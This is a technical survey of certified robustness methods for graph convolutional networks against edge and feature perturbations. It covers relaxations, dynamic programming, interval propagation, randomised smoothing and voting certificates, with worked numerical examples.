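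The weights are not convex functions of the edges, so letting each edge take a fractional value doesn't help. Zügner and Günnemann therefore optimise over the entries of $\hat A$ directly, within limits derived from the budget. For example, if the attacker can delete at most $q$ edges per node, the weight between $i$ and $j$ must lie between 0 and $1/\sqrt{(d_i - q)(d_j - q)}$, as long as both degrees exceed $q$. They handle the products of variables with branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the variables' ranges and solves a linear program at each step. The search tightens a lower and an upper bound on the minimum of the relaxed problem, and stops once either bound crosses zero. On Cora-ML, about 80% of the runs stopped within 50 iterations.

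A positive lower bound certifies a node as robust, but a negative upper bound leaves the node undecided, because the matrix that produced it may not correspond to any real graph and the hidden units are still relaxed. The method therefore gives only a lower bound on the share of robust nodes, even when the search solves the relaxed problem exactly. Zügner and Günnemann (2020) report that it certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. They also found that a single edge change can alter the predictions for up to 11% of nodes, so some uncertified nodes really are fragile.

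### The first certificate for whole graphs

A whole-graph classifier pools the vectors of all nodes, so a certifier can't reduce the problem to a small neighbourhood. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificate for such GCNs under edge changes with both local and global budgets. The certificate gives a lower bound on the share of graphs that are robust, and an attack from the same paper gives an upper bound.

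Their network has one averaging step. Each node takes the plain mean of its own feature vector and those of its neighbours, applies a weight matrix $W$ and an activation $\sigma$, and the network then averages the results over all $n$ nodes and multiplies by an output matrix. The activation is either ReLU or linear, meaning that it leaves its input unchanged. (The method also covers weighted pooling, if the weights depend on the features but not on the edges.) Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, let $A_i$ be row $i$ of this matrix, and let $u_c$ be the output weights of class $c$. The lead of class $y$ over class $c$ is

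$$F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(A_i), \qquad f_i(A_i) = \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}x_j}{1 + \sum_j A_{ij}}\,W\right)(u_y - u_c).$$

With only one averaging step, the margin contains no products of unknown weights and unknown hidden values. Each term depends on a single row of the adjacency matrix, so the margin splits into one piece per node. The attacker may add or delete up to $\Delta$ edges in total and up to $\delta$ at each node, where $\delta$ can vary by node. Only the global budget and the requirement that the matrix stay symmetric link the rows.

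### The dynamic program

Jin and colleagues first drop the symmetry requirement, so the attacker can change entry $(i,j)$ without changing $(j,i)$. The total number of changed entries is $2\Delta$, because each undirected edge corresponds to two entries. For each node $i$, they compute $a_i(k)$, the smallest value that $f_i$ can take after exactly $k$ changes in row $i$.

With linear activation, this is easy even though the degrees change. The algorithm tries every split of the $k$ changes into deletions and additions. Each split fixes the node's new degree, so the denominator is constant and each change again has a fixed effect. Sorting then finds the best deletions and the best additions.

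It remains to divide the global budget among the nodes. Let $s_i(j)$ be the smallest total for the first $i$ nodes with $j$ changes between them. Then

$$s_i(j) = \min_k\ \bigl[\, s_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k) \,\bigr],$$

where $k$ runs over the numbers of changes that the local budget allows at node $i$. The smallest value of $s_n(j)$ over all $j \le 2\Delta$ is the exact minimum without the symmetry requirement. An algorithm of this kind, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, is a dynamic program.

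Taking the most damaging change at each step would not be enough. Suppose that only two nodes matter, and that the budget allows two changed entries:

| | No change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| $a_2$ | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A greedy attacker would first make a change at node 2, which lowers the total by 1.5, and then one at node 1, which lowers it by another 1. The total is then 1, and the prediction seems safe. The dynamic program also checks the result of making both changes at node 1, which gives a total of −2 + 1.5 = −0.5.

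### The Lagrangian dual

Dropping symmetry is a relaxation, so the resulting minimum is already a valid lower bound, but it may be too low. Suppose deleting an edge lowers the margin by 3 through row $i$ and raises it by 2 through row $j$. A real deletion lowers the margin by 1, but without symmetry an attacker can delete the entry in row $i$ and keep the one in row $j$, which lowers the margin by 3.

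Jin and colleagues restore most of what this loses by putting a price on disagreement between the two entries:

$$\min_{A\ \text{symmetric}} F(A)\ \ \ge\ \ \max_{\Lambda}\ \min_{A}\ \Bigl[\,F(A) + \sum_{i,j}\Lambda_{ij}\,(A_{ij} - A_{ji})\Bigr].$$

Both minima are over matrices within the budgets, but on the right the matrix need not be symmetric. For a symmetric matrix the added sum is zero, so any multipliers $\Lambda$ give a lower bound. In the example, the multipliers could add 2 to the objective for deleting the entry in row $i$ and subtract 2 for deleting the one in row $j$. The first deletion then does damage of 1 and the second does none, so the relaxed minimum equals the real one.

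The added sum also splits by rows, so the dynamic program still solves the inner problem exactly. The algorithm then adjusts the multipliers wherever the two entries for an edge disagree, and repeats. As with the 2019 dual, stopping at any time gives a valid bound. Even with the best multipliers, the bound may be below the true minimum, because the graphs are discrete.

### The convex envelope

With ReLU, the combined effect of several changes is not the sum of their separate effects, even when the degree is fixed, so the algorithm has to try every combination of changes in a row of the adjacency matrix. There are 4,495 ways to make three changes to a node's edges in a graph of 32 nodes, and about 3.7 million in a graph of 284 nodes. Jin and colleagues therefore use a different lower bound for ReLU.

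Jin and colleagues begin by applying the triangle relaxation to the sum over a node and its neighbours, before dividing by the degree. They can do this because the degree is positive, so dividing before or after the ReLU gives the same result. As in 2019, an undetermined unit that the attacker wants to be large follows the upper edge of the triangle. All other units keep their exact ReLU. The 2019 dual also replaced the kinked lower boundary with a sloped line, but Jin and colleagues can keep the kink because a ReLU with a positive coefficient is already convex. In their comparison, this version certified clearly more graphs than two alternatives that used lines on both sides.

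Dividing by the degree still makes each node's term nonconvex, so the algorithm replaces the term with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. To compute the envelope, the algorithm fixes a degree, solves the convex problem that remains, and scans over the possible degrees. The sum of these envelopes is convex and is also defined for fractional edges. Minimising it over all fractional graphs that are symmetric and respect the budgets gives the lower bound. Minimising over the smallest convex set containing the real graphs would give a bound at least as tight, but one step is NP-hard, so Jin and colleagues used this slightly larger set. In their experiments, the two sets gave very close results.

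### The attack

The upper bound requires an actual altered graph, which Jin and colleagues find with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The method works on two copies of the graph. One must stay within the budgets, which the dynamic program can ensure, and the other must be symmetric. The algorithm updates the copies in turn, with a growing penalty for differences between them, and then tries to improve the result by adding, removing or swapping single edges. If the real network changes its prediction on the final graph, that graph is a counterexample.

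ADMM is not guaranteed to find the worst graph, but it lowered the networks' accuracy more than the 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues, both with and without robust training, so it gives a tighter upper bound.

### Where the bounds meet, and where they don't

Jin and colleagues tested networks with 32 hidden units on four public graph datasets. They used 30% of the graphs for training and 50% for testing.

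| Collection | Graphs | Classes | Median nodes | Median edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 600 | 6 | 32 | 120 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 2 | 27 | 58 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 2 | 26 | 98 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 17 | 38 |

The global budget ran from 1 to 20 edges. The local budget depended on a node's degree $d_v$ and an attack strength $s$:

$$\delta_v = \max(0,\ d_v - d_{\max} + s),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph. If $d_{\max}$ is 5 and $s$ is 3, nodes of degree 5, 4 and 3 allow three, two and one changes respectively, and all others allow none. At $s = 3$, about 60% of the nodes in a graph had a positive budget. An edge can change only if both endpoints have one, so this attacker is much weaker than a global budget of 20 suggests. This helps explain why the certified share levels off instead of falling to zero as the global budget grows.

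Jin and colleagues plot the shares as curves and describe the gap in words. On Enzymes, the gap was almost zero with linear activation, so they knew the robust share nearly exactly. With ReLU, the gap stayed below 20% of the graphs. They conclude that relaxing ReLU causes the gap, and the two calculations support this. In the linear case, the dynamic program treats both budgets and the changing degrees exactly and relaxes only the symmetry requirement. In the ReLU case, the lower bound also relaxes the hidden units, while the attack uses the real ones. Later work, such as *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024), used mixed-integer programming to verify graph networks.

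NCI1 is an exception, because its gap at $s = 2$ and $s = 3$ was larger with linear activation than with ReLU. In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer asked why. Jin and colleagues answer only that the lower bound is still a relaxation, so exceptions can occur. The comparison is also between separately trained networks, and a network with many margins close to zero leaves more graphs undecided even if its bounds are tighter. A weak attack also widens the gap, just as a loose certificate does. The gap on other datasets may therefore have a different cause from the gap on Enzymes.

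The gaps on Enzymes also come from robustly trained networks. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of training penalty as the 2019 work, with $s = 3$ and no global limit, and report that it significantly increased the certified share without hurting accuracy. Because this training optimizes a network for good bounds, the gap may be wider for an ordinarily trained network.

On PROTEINS, even the ordinarily trained linear network had a certificate for every test graph at every budget, a robust share of 100%. In a separate comparison with 64 hidden units, linear networks of this type were about 64% accurate on the same two-class task. The 100% robust share may therefore be poor evidence of how well the network uses the graph. On Enzymes, which has six classes, accuracy was around 30%.

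### Depth and scale

One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the graphs were too small, since networks derived from brain scans usually have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Jin and colleagues responded with results on DD, a collection whose graphs have a median of 284 nodes and 716 edges. The times below are averages per graph and per class, for a global budget of 20 and $s = 3$.

| Activation | Enzymes (32 nodes) | DD (284 nodes) |
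|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.37 s | 7.3 s |
| ReLU | 1 s | 28 s |

The reviewer accepted this as evidence that the method handles larger graphs, and it does handle graphs with hundreds of nodes. In theory the running time grows with the square of the number of nodes, and in these measurements it grows somewhat more slowly. If either rate continued, a ReLU certificate for a graph of 10,000 nodes would take roughly one and a half to ten hours per class.

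Another reviewer doubted that anyone could learn a good model from 180 Enzymes graphs. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment using 80% of the graphs for training and found a similar gap, though the results varied a lot because the test set was small.

The restriction to one layer attracted less attention. One review mentions it in its summary but does not list it as a weakness. The restriction matters more than that suggests, because the calculation depends on a margin that splits into one piece per row. With a second averaging step, a node's contribution also depends on its neighbours' rows. Jin and colleagues sketch an extension that starts from a linear approximation of the margin and subtracts the most that the margin's curvature could add to the damage. They name two ways to tighten this bound, but all their experiments use one layer. They argue that GCNs rarely benefit from more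 than two layers and that a graph classifier, which has extra output weights, can do without the second layer. But a one-layer network mixes information only between direct neighbours, and the tested certificate can't be used for deeper networks.

Both certificates from 2020 also depend on the formulas of the GCN. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) criticizes this dependence and certifies a smoothed classifier instead.

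### Changing the distance between graphs

All these budgets count edges, but two graphs can differ in many edges and still be isomorphic, meaning that renumbering the nodes of one turns it into the other. *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) kept the local and global budgets and added a third limit, based on a distance that ignores the numbering.

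The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares how far apart the nodes are within each graph. Let $C_{ij}$ be the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$ in the altered graph and $D_{pq}$ the distance between nodes $p$ and $q$ in the original. Then

$$\mathrm{GW}(C, D) = \min_P \sum_{i,j,p,q} (C_{ij} - D_{pq})^2\, P_{ip}\, P_{jq},$$

where $P_{ip}$ is the extent to which the matching pairs node $i$ with node $p$. For isomorphic graphs some matching makes the sum zero. Jin, Yu and Zhang measure distances within a graph by treating each edge as an electrical resistor, and use a variant of the formula that is easier to bound.

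The new limit allows a different set of graphs than an edge budget does. Among the 12-node molecules in MUTAG, one isomorphic pair differs in 10 edges but has a distance of zero. Another pair differs in only 3 edges but has a distance of at least 2.93. A budget of four edges would allow only the second change, while a distance limit of 1 would allow only the first.

Even the easier variant of the distance is intractable to compute exactly, so the certificate and the attack use opposite bounds on it. The certificate uses a lower bound, which includes every allowed graph along with some that are too far away, so a proof that covers all of these also covers the allowed ones. The attack uses an upper bound, which guarantees that any graph it finds is within the limit.

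The distance limit is added to the edge budgets, so it can only reduce the attacker's options. The robust share under all three limits is therefore at least as large as under the edge budgets alone. Certificates for the edge budgets remain valid, but counterexamples may violate the distance limit. For example, any deletion that disconnects the graph makes the distance infinite, so no finite limit permits it.

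On MUTAG, the undecided share stayed below 20% at distance limits of 1 and 10, with one change per node and up to 10 changes overall. As expected, raising the distance limit from 1 to 10 produced fewer certificates and more successful attacks. Jin, Yu and Zhang used only linear activation so that looseness from ReLU would not affect the comparison.

A change can alter the prediction even when the distance is zero, because the formula compares only the edges and ignores which features each node has. If an attacker turns the chain carbon–oxygen–nitrogen into oxygen–carbon–nitrogen, the graph is still a chain of three atoms, so the distance is zero. But each atom keeps its features and now averages over different neighbours, so the prediction may change.

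The accuracy figures suggest another reason for caution, because Jin, Yu and Zhang's robustly trained GCNs were not much more accurate than a network that uses only the node features. That network ignores the edges, so it is perfectly robust to edge changes. On MUTAG, the GCN was 67.4% accurate and the other network 65.0%. On three other collections of molecules, the GCN's advantage was about half a percentage point or less.

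## 2020 to 2025: why most certifiers prove only one side

The 2019 method of Zügner and Günnemann calculates how much damage each flip could do, so when a proof fails, the worst flips can be identified and tested on the real network. Most later certifiers leave either the individual changes or the network's formulas out of the calculation, which makes them faster or lets them cover more kinds of network. Their proofs are still valid, but a failed proof doesn't show which changes to test.

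### Interval propagation

*Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2020) proposed a faster certificate for feature flips. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program once on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on one input at a time. Here the description is an interval (a minimum and a maximum) for each number the network computes.

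Liu and colleagues start their intervals at the inputs to the first hidden units, because intervals on the binary features themselves would all run from 0 to 1 and allow every possible input, whatever the budget. They use a single budget of $q$ flips. Chen and colleagues later named the two variants of this bound TopK and Max. TopK adds the $q$ largest increases to a unit's original value, much like the 2019 activation bounds. Max multiplies the single largest increase by $q$, which avoids sorting the increases. If flips could raise a unit's input by 5, 4 or 2 and the budget is three, TopK allows a rise of 11 and Max a rise of 15.

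The remaining layers need only simple arithmetic. The averaging weights are positive, so averaging the minima gives the new minimum, and likewise for the maxima. In a linear layer, the lower end of each output combines positive weights with minima and negative weights with maxima:

$$\underline z_j = \sum_k \left( \max(W_{kj}, 0)\,\underline a_k + \min(W_{kj}, 0)\,\overline a_k \right) + b_j,$$

where $\underline a_k$ and $\overline a_k$ are the ends of the interval for input $k$. The upper end swaps the two. ReLU then acts on each end separately. If the lower end of the predicted class's lead is positive for every rival, the node has a certificate.

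In the two-node example, one flip can put the input of either hidden unit anywhere from −1 to 1, so both hidden values range from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the margin $c - h_1 - h_2$ is therefore $c - 2$. TopK and Max give the same result here because the budget is one.

| Calculation | Largest $h_1 + h_2$ | Lowest margin | Proves robustness if |
|---|---|---|---|
| trying every flip | 1 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1$ |
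| triangle relaxation (2019) | 1.5 | $c - 1.5$ | $c > 1.5$ |
| intervals | 2 | $c - 2$ | $c > 2$ |

At $c = 1.6$, the 2019 relaxation succeeds but the intervals fail, because they allow both hidden values to be 1 at once. Liu and colleagues attribute the looseness of their method to treating the hidden units independently in this way.

The loss can occur even when ReLU has no effect. In an example by Chen and colleagues, two hidden units, with values $a$ and $b$, stay on for every allowed change. The predicted class has the score $a + b$ and its rival has the score $b$, so the lead is $a$. One flip leaves $a$ between 0.5 and 1 and $b$ between 1 and 2, so the prediction is robust. But separate intervals for the two scores allow a lead of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, because they let $b$ be 1 in one score and 2 in the other. Liu and colleagues' formula first subtracts the rival's final weights from those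 of the predicted class, so $b$ cancels and this loss disappears. The same loss can still occur between earlier layers, where there is no such subtraction.

A failed interval proof doesn't yield a counterexample because its worst case may combine incompatible flips. To reach $c - 2$ in the two-node example, an attacker would have to flip a first feature for $h_1$ and a second feature for $h_2$, which exceeds the budget. Even if the method recorded the flips behind each extreme, the records would conflict, and by the last layer it keeps only two numbers per unit. No counterexample exists at $c = 1.6$, while all four flips are counterexamples at $c = 0.9$, but the method doesn't identify any of them. Chen and colleagues' own method can propose counterexamples because it keeps a coefficient for each input feature.

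The interval method is faster because its matrix operations update the intervals of all nodes together. Liu and colleagues certified Cora-ML in under a second, compared with 24 seconds for the 2019 method, but they certified only about half as many flips per node. On PubMed, TopK took 6 seconds, Max took 1 second and the 2019 method took 90 seconds. The interval method's running time stayed almost constant as the budget grew.

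### Randomised smoothing

Interval propagation bounds the original GCN, whereas randomised smoothing replaces it with a smoothed classifier, which runs the original network on randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. Gao, Hu and Gong (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing*, applied this method to GCNs that label whole graphs. They objected that earlier certificates were often too slow for large models and depended on the network's formulas. Wang, Jia and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, derived a certificate that covers both node and graph classification.

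Let the vector $s$ record, for each node pair that the attacker may change, whether the two nodes share an edge. The noise $\varepsilon$ reverses each entry independently with a fixed probability. If $f$ is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(s) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\left( f(s \oplus \varepsilon) = c \right),$$

where $\oplus$ reverses the entries of $s$ that $\varepsilon$ marks.

Suppose the noise reverses each pair with probability 0.2, and the network predicts class A on 95% of the noisy copies. An attacker then changes one pair. The certificate depends on the lowest probability with which the network could predict A on noisy copies of the altered graph.

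The same copies can arise from both graphs, but with different probabilities. The noise treats the unchanged pairs identically, so only the changed pair matters. A copy is four times as likely to come from the graph it matches at that pair as from the other, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. In the worst case, the 5% of copies on which the network fails to predict A all match the altered graph at that pair. Their share then rises from 5% to 20%, and A keeps 80%. Since A still has a majority, no single change can alter the smoothed prediction.

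For two changes, there are three groups of copies:

| Changed pairs that look as the attacker left them | Probability from the original graph | Probability from the altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| one | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| both | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The worst allocation first puts 0.04 of failure in the last group, where it becomes 0.64, then puts the remaining 0.01 in the middle group, where it stays 0.01. Failures now total 0.65, so A's probability may be only 0.35, and the certificate fails. At this noise level, certifying two changes requires A to start above about 0.969, and certifying three requires about 0.992. Wang and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to prove that no other allocation is worse. Their full rule also bounds the most likely rival's probability from above, so A can win without a majority.

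Stronger noise makes the two graphs harder to tell apart. At a reversal probability of 0.3, a starting probability of 0.95 would be enough to certify four changes. But the network also has to classify noisier graphs, so A's starting probability usually falls. At a reversal probability of 0.5, the noisy copies contain no information about the original edges. Wang and colleagues note that the smoothed classifier is then perfectly robust to edge changes, but only because it has to rely on the node features.

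An evaluator cannot try every possible copy, so it has to estimate A's probability from a sample. Wang and colleagues use 10,000 copies per node by default and compute a lower limit with 99.9% confidence. If the classifier predicts A for 9,600 copies and there are seven classes, that limit is roughly 0.95. At that confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For the 100 nodes they tested on each citation graph, the guaranteed chance that all the certificates are correct is only 90%.

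Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. This share can be smaller than the lower bound on robustness because it excludes certified predictions that are wrong. With 50,000 copies per node, the smoothed GCN on Cora had a certified accuracy of 55% at 5 edge changes, 50% at 10 and 49% at 15. On MUTAG, a different graph network reached 45%, 45% and 40%. MUTAG has only two classes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer could be right on at least half of the whole dataset, and no attack could change its answer. The MUTAG figures are therefore weak evidence of a useful classifier, and the test set had only about 19 graphs.

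### Noise that keeps a graph sparse

Reversing edges and non-edges with equal probability suits graphs badly, because most node pairs share no edge. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours among 2,707 other papers. At Wang and colleagues' default reversal probability of 0.3, the noise would delete about one of its real edges and add about 810 false ones. The few remaining real edges can have little influence on the prediction, which may help explain why certified accuracy barely fell between 10 and 15 changes.

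Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, found that a certificate often has to account for this sparsity to prove anything useful. Their noise has separate probabilities, $p^+$ for adding an edge and $p^-$ for deleting one. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) explains that the noisy copies stay sparse if $p^+$ is much smaller than $p^-$, and describes these certificates as the state of the art for graph networks at that time. The time needed to compute the certificate does not depend on the size of the input, although the time needed to run the network on the noisy copies does.

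Separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges allow less destructive noise, but the certificate can then give good protection against deletions and almost none against insertions. Take $p^+ = 0.001$ and $p^- = 0.4$, so that a Cora paper gains about three false edges instead of 810, and let A again start at 0.95. If the attacker deletes an edge, a copy without it is about 2.5 times as likely to come from the altered graph as from the original (0.999 against 0.4). Failures grow from 5% to at most 12.5%, so the prediction is certified. If the attacker adds an edge, a copy that contains it is 600 times as likely to come from the altered graph (0.6 against 0.001). Such copies make up only 0.1% of the original graph's copies but 60% of the altered graph's, and all of them could be failures, so the certificate fails.

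*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* later refined the noise by adding it only to a randomly chosen part of the input. This gives stronger guarantees at high accuracy against attackers who can alter only some parts of the input. The paper's experiments include node classification.

### What a failed smoothing certificate leaves open

The figure of 0.35 after two changes describes the worst classifier that predicts A on 95% of the noisy copies, rather than the GCN under test, because the calculation uses no other fact about the network. Wang and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that for any larger number of changes than it certifies, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its prediction or end in a tie. They construct that classifier by assigning each region of noisy copies the least favourable class. The real GCN may behave very differently, so even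 a tight certificate can leave a wide gap between the two bounds on the robust share. Wang and colleagues leave using more information about the network to future work.

The failure also does not indicate which edges to test. When all reversal probabilities are equal, the worst case is the same for every set of two changes, so there is no reason to test one set before another. Checking a set takes thousands of runs on the altered graph, compared with one for an ordinary GCN, and the result is again statistical.

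A certificate for the smoothed classifier also doesn't apply to the original network. For example, a network might predict A on every possible graph with 20 node pairs except one, which differs from the input in a single pair. Changing that pair alters the original network's prediction. But noise that reverses each pair with probability 0.2 produces that exact graph with probability $0.2 \times 0.8^{19}$, or about 0.3%. The smoothed classifier therefore gives A a probability of about 99.7% and has a certificate for at least three changes.

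### Splitting the graph into votes

Voting methods also certify a replacement for the original classifier, but they don't use random sampling. GNNCert (Xia et al., 2024) splits a graph into subgraphs, runs a classifier on each and returns the class with the most votes. It handles only whole-graph classification. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended the approach to the classification of single nodes and to attackers who can insert or delete nodes as well as change edges and features.

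The simplest version divides the edges among $T$ subgraphs, each of which keeps all nodes and features. A hash function assigns each edge to a subgraph by turning the numbers of its two endpoints into a scrambled but repeatable number. Each edge's placement doesn't depend on the other edges, so an attacker who adds or deletes one edge alters exactly one subgraph and at most one vote.

Let $V_A$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $V_B$ the number for the runner-up. An altered subgraph does the most damage if its vote moves from A to B, which reduces the lead by two. After $m$ changes, the lead is still at least $V_A - V_B - 2m$. Li and Wang break ties in favour of the class with the smaller index, so the largest number of changes with a certificate is

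$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{V_A - V_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 0 if A wins a tie with B and 1 if it loses one.

Suppose 30 subgraphs cast 21 votes for class A, 7 for class B and 2 for a third class. A leads by 14 votes, and after six changes it would still lead by at least 2. Seven changes could produce a 14 to 14 tie, which A wins only if it has the smaller index. With eight changes, B could win by 15 to 13.

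An attacker who inserts a node with many edges can alter many subgraphs at once, which defeats this version. Li and Wang's second version treats each edge as two arrows, one in each direction, and places all the arrows leaving a node in the same subgraph. A node can influence others only along its outgoing arrows, so an inserted node affects at most one vote for a given target, no matter how many edges it has. Rewriting all of an existing node's features also affects at most one vote.

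This argument does not hold if the altered node is the target itself. Every subgraph contains the target's features, and the network uses them in every vote, so changing them could change all the votes. Li and Wang state their theorem for any target, but their proof only shows that an altered node has no influence on other nodes in the remaining subgraphs. The exception matters in practice because one of their examples is a fake user who edits their own profile to avoid detection.

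As with smoothing, a failed certificate rests on a worst-case assumption about the network, here that each altered subgraph switches its vote to the runner-up. The rule doesn't include a check of whether any edit would cause this, so in the example above, eight changes might not move a single vote. Someone could search each subgraph for an edit that moves its vote to B, and eight such edits in different subgraphs would make a counterexample if they fit the budget. But that search would be a separate attack, and the certificate can't be used to guide it.

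### What the votes cost

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for nodes at 200 changes and about 60% for whole graphs at 10 changes. On their node datasets, the voting classifier's overall accuracy was at most 5 percentage points below an ordinary GCN's. The table gives their accuracies and test times, and the test times of a smoothing method that Lai and colleagues designed in 2024 against inserted nodes. Amazon-C is a denser graph of 13,752 nodes.

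| Graph | GCN accuracy | Voting accuracy (edges split) | Voting accuracy (nodes split) | GCN time | Voting time (edges split) | Smoothing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% | 0.01 s | 7.4 s | 1,658 s |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% | 0.01 s | 8.4 s | 1,943 s |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% | 0.02 s | 45 s | 60,589 s |
| Amazon-C | 81% | 76% | 76% | 0.08 s | 35 s | 15,792 s |

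Voting took about 440 times as long as a single GCN on Amazon-C and over 2,000 times as long on PubMed, but smoothing needs 50,000 noisy copies and took almost 17 hours on PubMed. Splitting the edges gave about the same certified accuracy as smoothing against inserted nodes with up to five edges each, and splitting the nodes gave much higher accuracy. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, voting took 107 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the undefended network, and accuracy fell from 72% to 68%. Li and Wang acknowledge that the overhead becomes significant on a graph this large.

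The classifier can be certified against 200 changes because it nearly ignores the edges. By the vote-margin rule, such a certificate requires a lead of at least 400 votes, and hence at least 400 subgraphs. Cora-ML has 8,416 edges, so each subgraph would contain only about 21 of them, spread over 2,995 papers. A typical paper has five or six neighbours, so it would have no edges in at least 394 of the 400 subgraphs. In all of these, the network receives the same isolated paper with the same features and must give the same vote, so the overall vote is nearly unanimous.

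Whole-graph classification is less extreme, because a subgraph can still contain edges from many parts of the graph. On PROTEINS, Li and Wang's method certified up to 15 changes to edges and features combined, while GNNCert certified up to 7. Li and Wang suggest that GNNCert does worse because it divides the features as well as the edges, leaving each of its many subgraphs with much less information.

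All these guarantees cover changes to the input of a trained network. Li and Wang warn that an attacker who tampers with training could shrink the lead their certificate depends on. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends voting to attacks on the training data, tolerating up to 25 changes for node classification and 30 for graph classification. The method's accuracy on Cora-ML was 68%, compared with 73% for an ordinary GCN.

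### Whether a guarantee on a substitute is enough

Chen and colleagues object that smoothing gives a probabilistic estimate for a modified network, when people usually want to know about the original one. This objection is sound if the purpose is to evaluate a GCN already deployed. A smoothing certifier does not give a lower bound on that GCN's robust share, however many copies the evaluator samples. Neither does voting, even though its guarantee involves no sampling error.

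Defenders of these methods can reply that an operator is free to deploy the smoothed or voting classifier instead. The certificate then covers exactly the classifier that users and attackers encounter. Li and Wang emphasise that no attack within the certified budget can succeed, even if the attacker knows the defence. Neither method depends on the network's formulas, so an operator can switch architectures without deriving a new relaxation.

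The reply is convincing where the operator accepts the extra computing time and the loss of accuracy, and where the edges aren't essential to the task. Interval propagation doesn't need this defence because it already certifies the original GCN. The reply also doesn't supply the missing upper bound. To get one, an evaluator must attack the smoothed or voting classifier directly, since a counterexample to the original GCN may not change the replacement's prediction.

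## 2024: a pair of bounds from linear inequalities, and a measure of the gap

Interval propagation certifies the original GCN quickly but doesn't record which flips cause the damage. The 2019 dual does, but it needs a separate backward pass for every target node and every rival class. Chen and colleagues looked for a calculation that runs forward, as interval propagation does, but keeps this information. Given a trained GCN, a graph with binary features and the two budgets, they aim to find lower and upper bounds on the robust share that are as close together as possible.

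### Two inequalities for every hidden unit

The interval method stores two numbers for each value $v$ that the network computes. Chen and colleagues store two linear functions of the input features instead, one that never exceeds $v$ and one that never falls below it:

$$\underline\alpha + \sum_{m,d} \underline\beta_{md}\, X_{md}\ \le\ v\ \le\ \overline\alpha + \sum_{m,d} \overline\beta_{md}\, X_{md}.$$

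Here $X_{md}$ is feature $d$ of node $m$, and the coefficients $\underline\beta_{md}$ and $\overline\beta_{md}$ measure how much flipping that feature could matter. The method is called polyhedra abstract interpretation because a set of points that satisfies several linear inequalities is a polyhedron.

The calculation starts with the features, where the lower and upper functions both equal the feature, and then carries the inequalities through the network one operation at a time. Averaging over neighbours is the easiest step. The weights are positive and don't change when features are flipped, so averaging the neighbours' lower functions gives a lower function for the average, and the same holds for the upper functions. To get an upper function for the output of a linear layer, the method uses the upper function of every input with a positive weight and the lower function of every input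 with a negative weight. It does the reverse to get a lower function.

Up to the first ReLU nothing is lost, because everything before it really is linear and the two functions coincide. In the two-node example, let $x_1$ be the number of first features an attacker has flipped, over both nodes together, and $x_2$ the number of second features. The inputs to the hidden units are then exactly

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.$$

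$z_1$ and $z_2$ can each reach 1 with a single flip. An interval would record only that, while the linear functions also show that the two require flips of different features.

### The least-area rule for ReLU

The method needs the range of each ReLU's input, $\underline z$ to $\overline z$. It finds each end by taking the flips that move the linear function furthest in that direction, with at most $q$ per node and $Q$ in total. If the range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU either returns its input unchanged or returns zero, so it does not loosen the inequalities.

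If the range straddles zero, the upper function follows the top edge of the same triangle that the 2019 method uses. The lower function has to be a line $\lambda z$ with a slope between 0 and 1, and here Chen and colleagues choose the slope that encloses the least area between the two lines. A short calculation gives that area as

$$\tfrac12\,\overline z\,(\overline z - \underline z)\ -\ \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\overline z^{\,2} - \underline z^{\,2}\right).$$

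It falls as $\lambda$ rises if the range reaches further above zero than below, and otherwise it rises or stays the same. So the best slope is always at one of the extremes: 1 when the unit is on for most of its range, 0 when it is off for most of it. (When the two halves are equal, as in the two-node example, either will do.)

By default, Zügner and Günnemann set the slope to the fraction of the range that is positive. For a range from −1 to 3, this gives a slope of 0.75 and an enclosed area of 3. A slope of 1 gives the smallest area, which is 2.

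A smaller area doesn't guarantee a better bound for a particular node, because the area averages the gap over the whole range of inputs, while the attacker chooses one point in that range. If the worst set of flips leaves the input at 2, the real unit returns 2, the least-area line also gives 2, and the default line gives only 1.5. But if the worst flips push the input down to −1, the real unit returns 0, and the default line is closer, at −0.75 compared with −1 for the least-area line.

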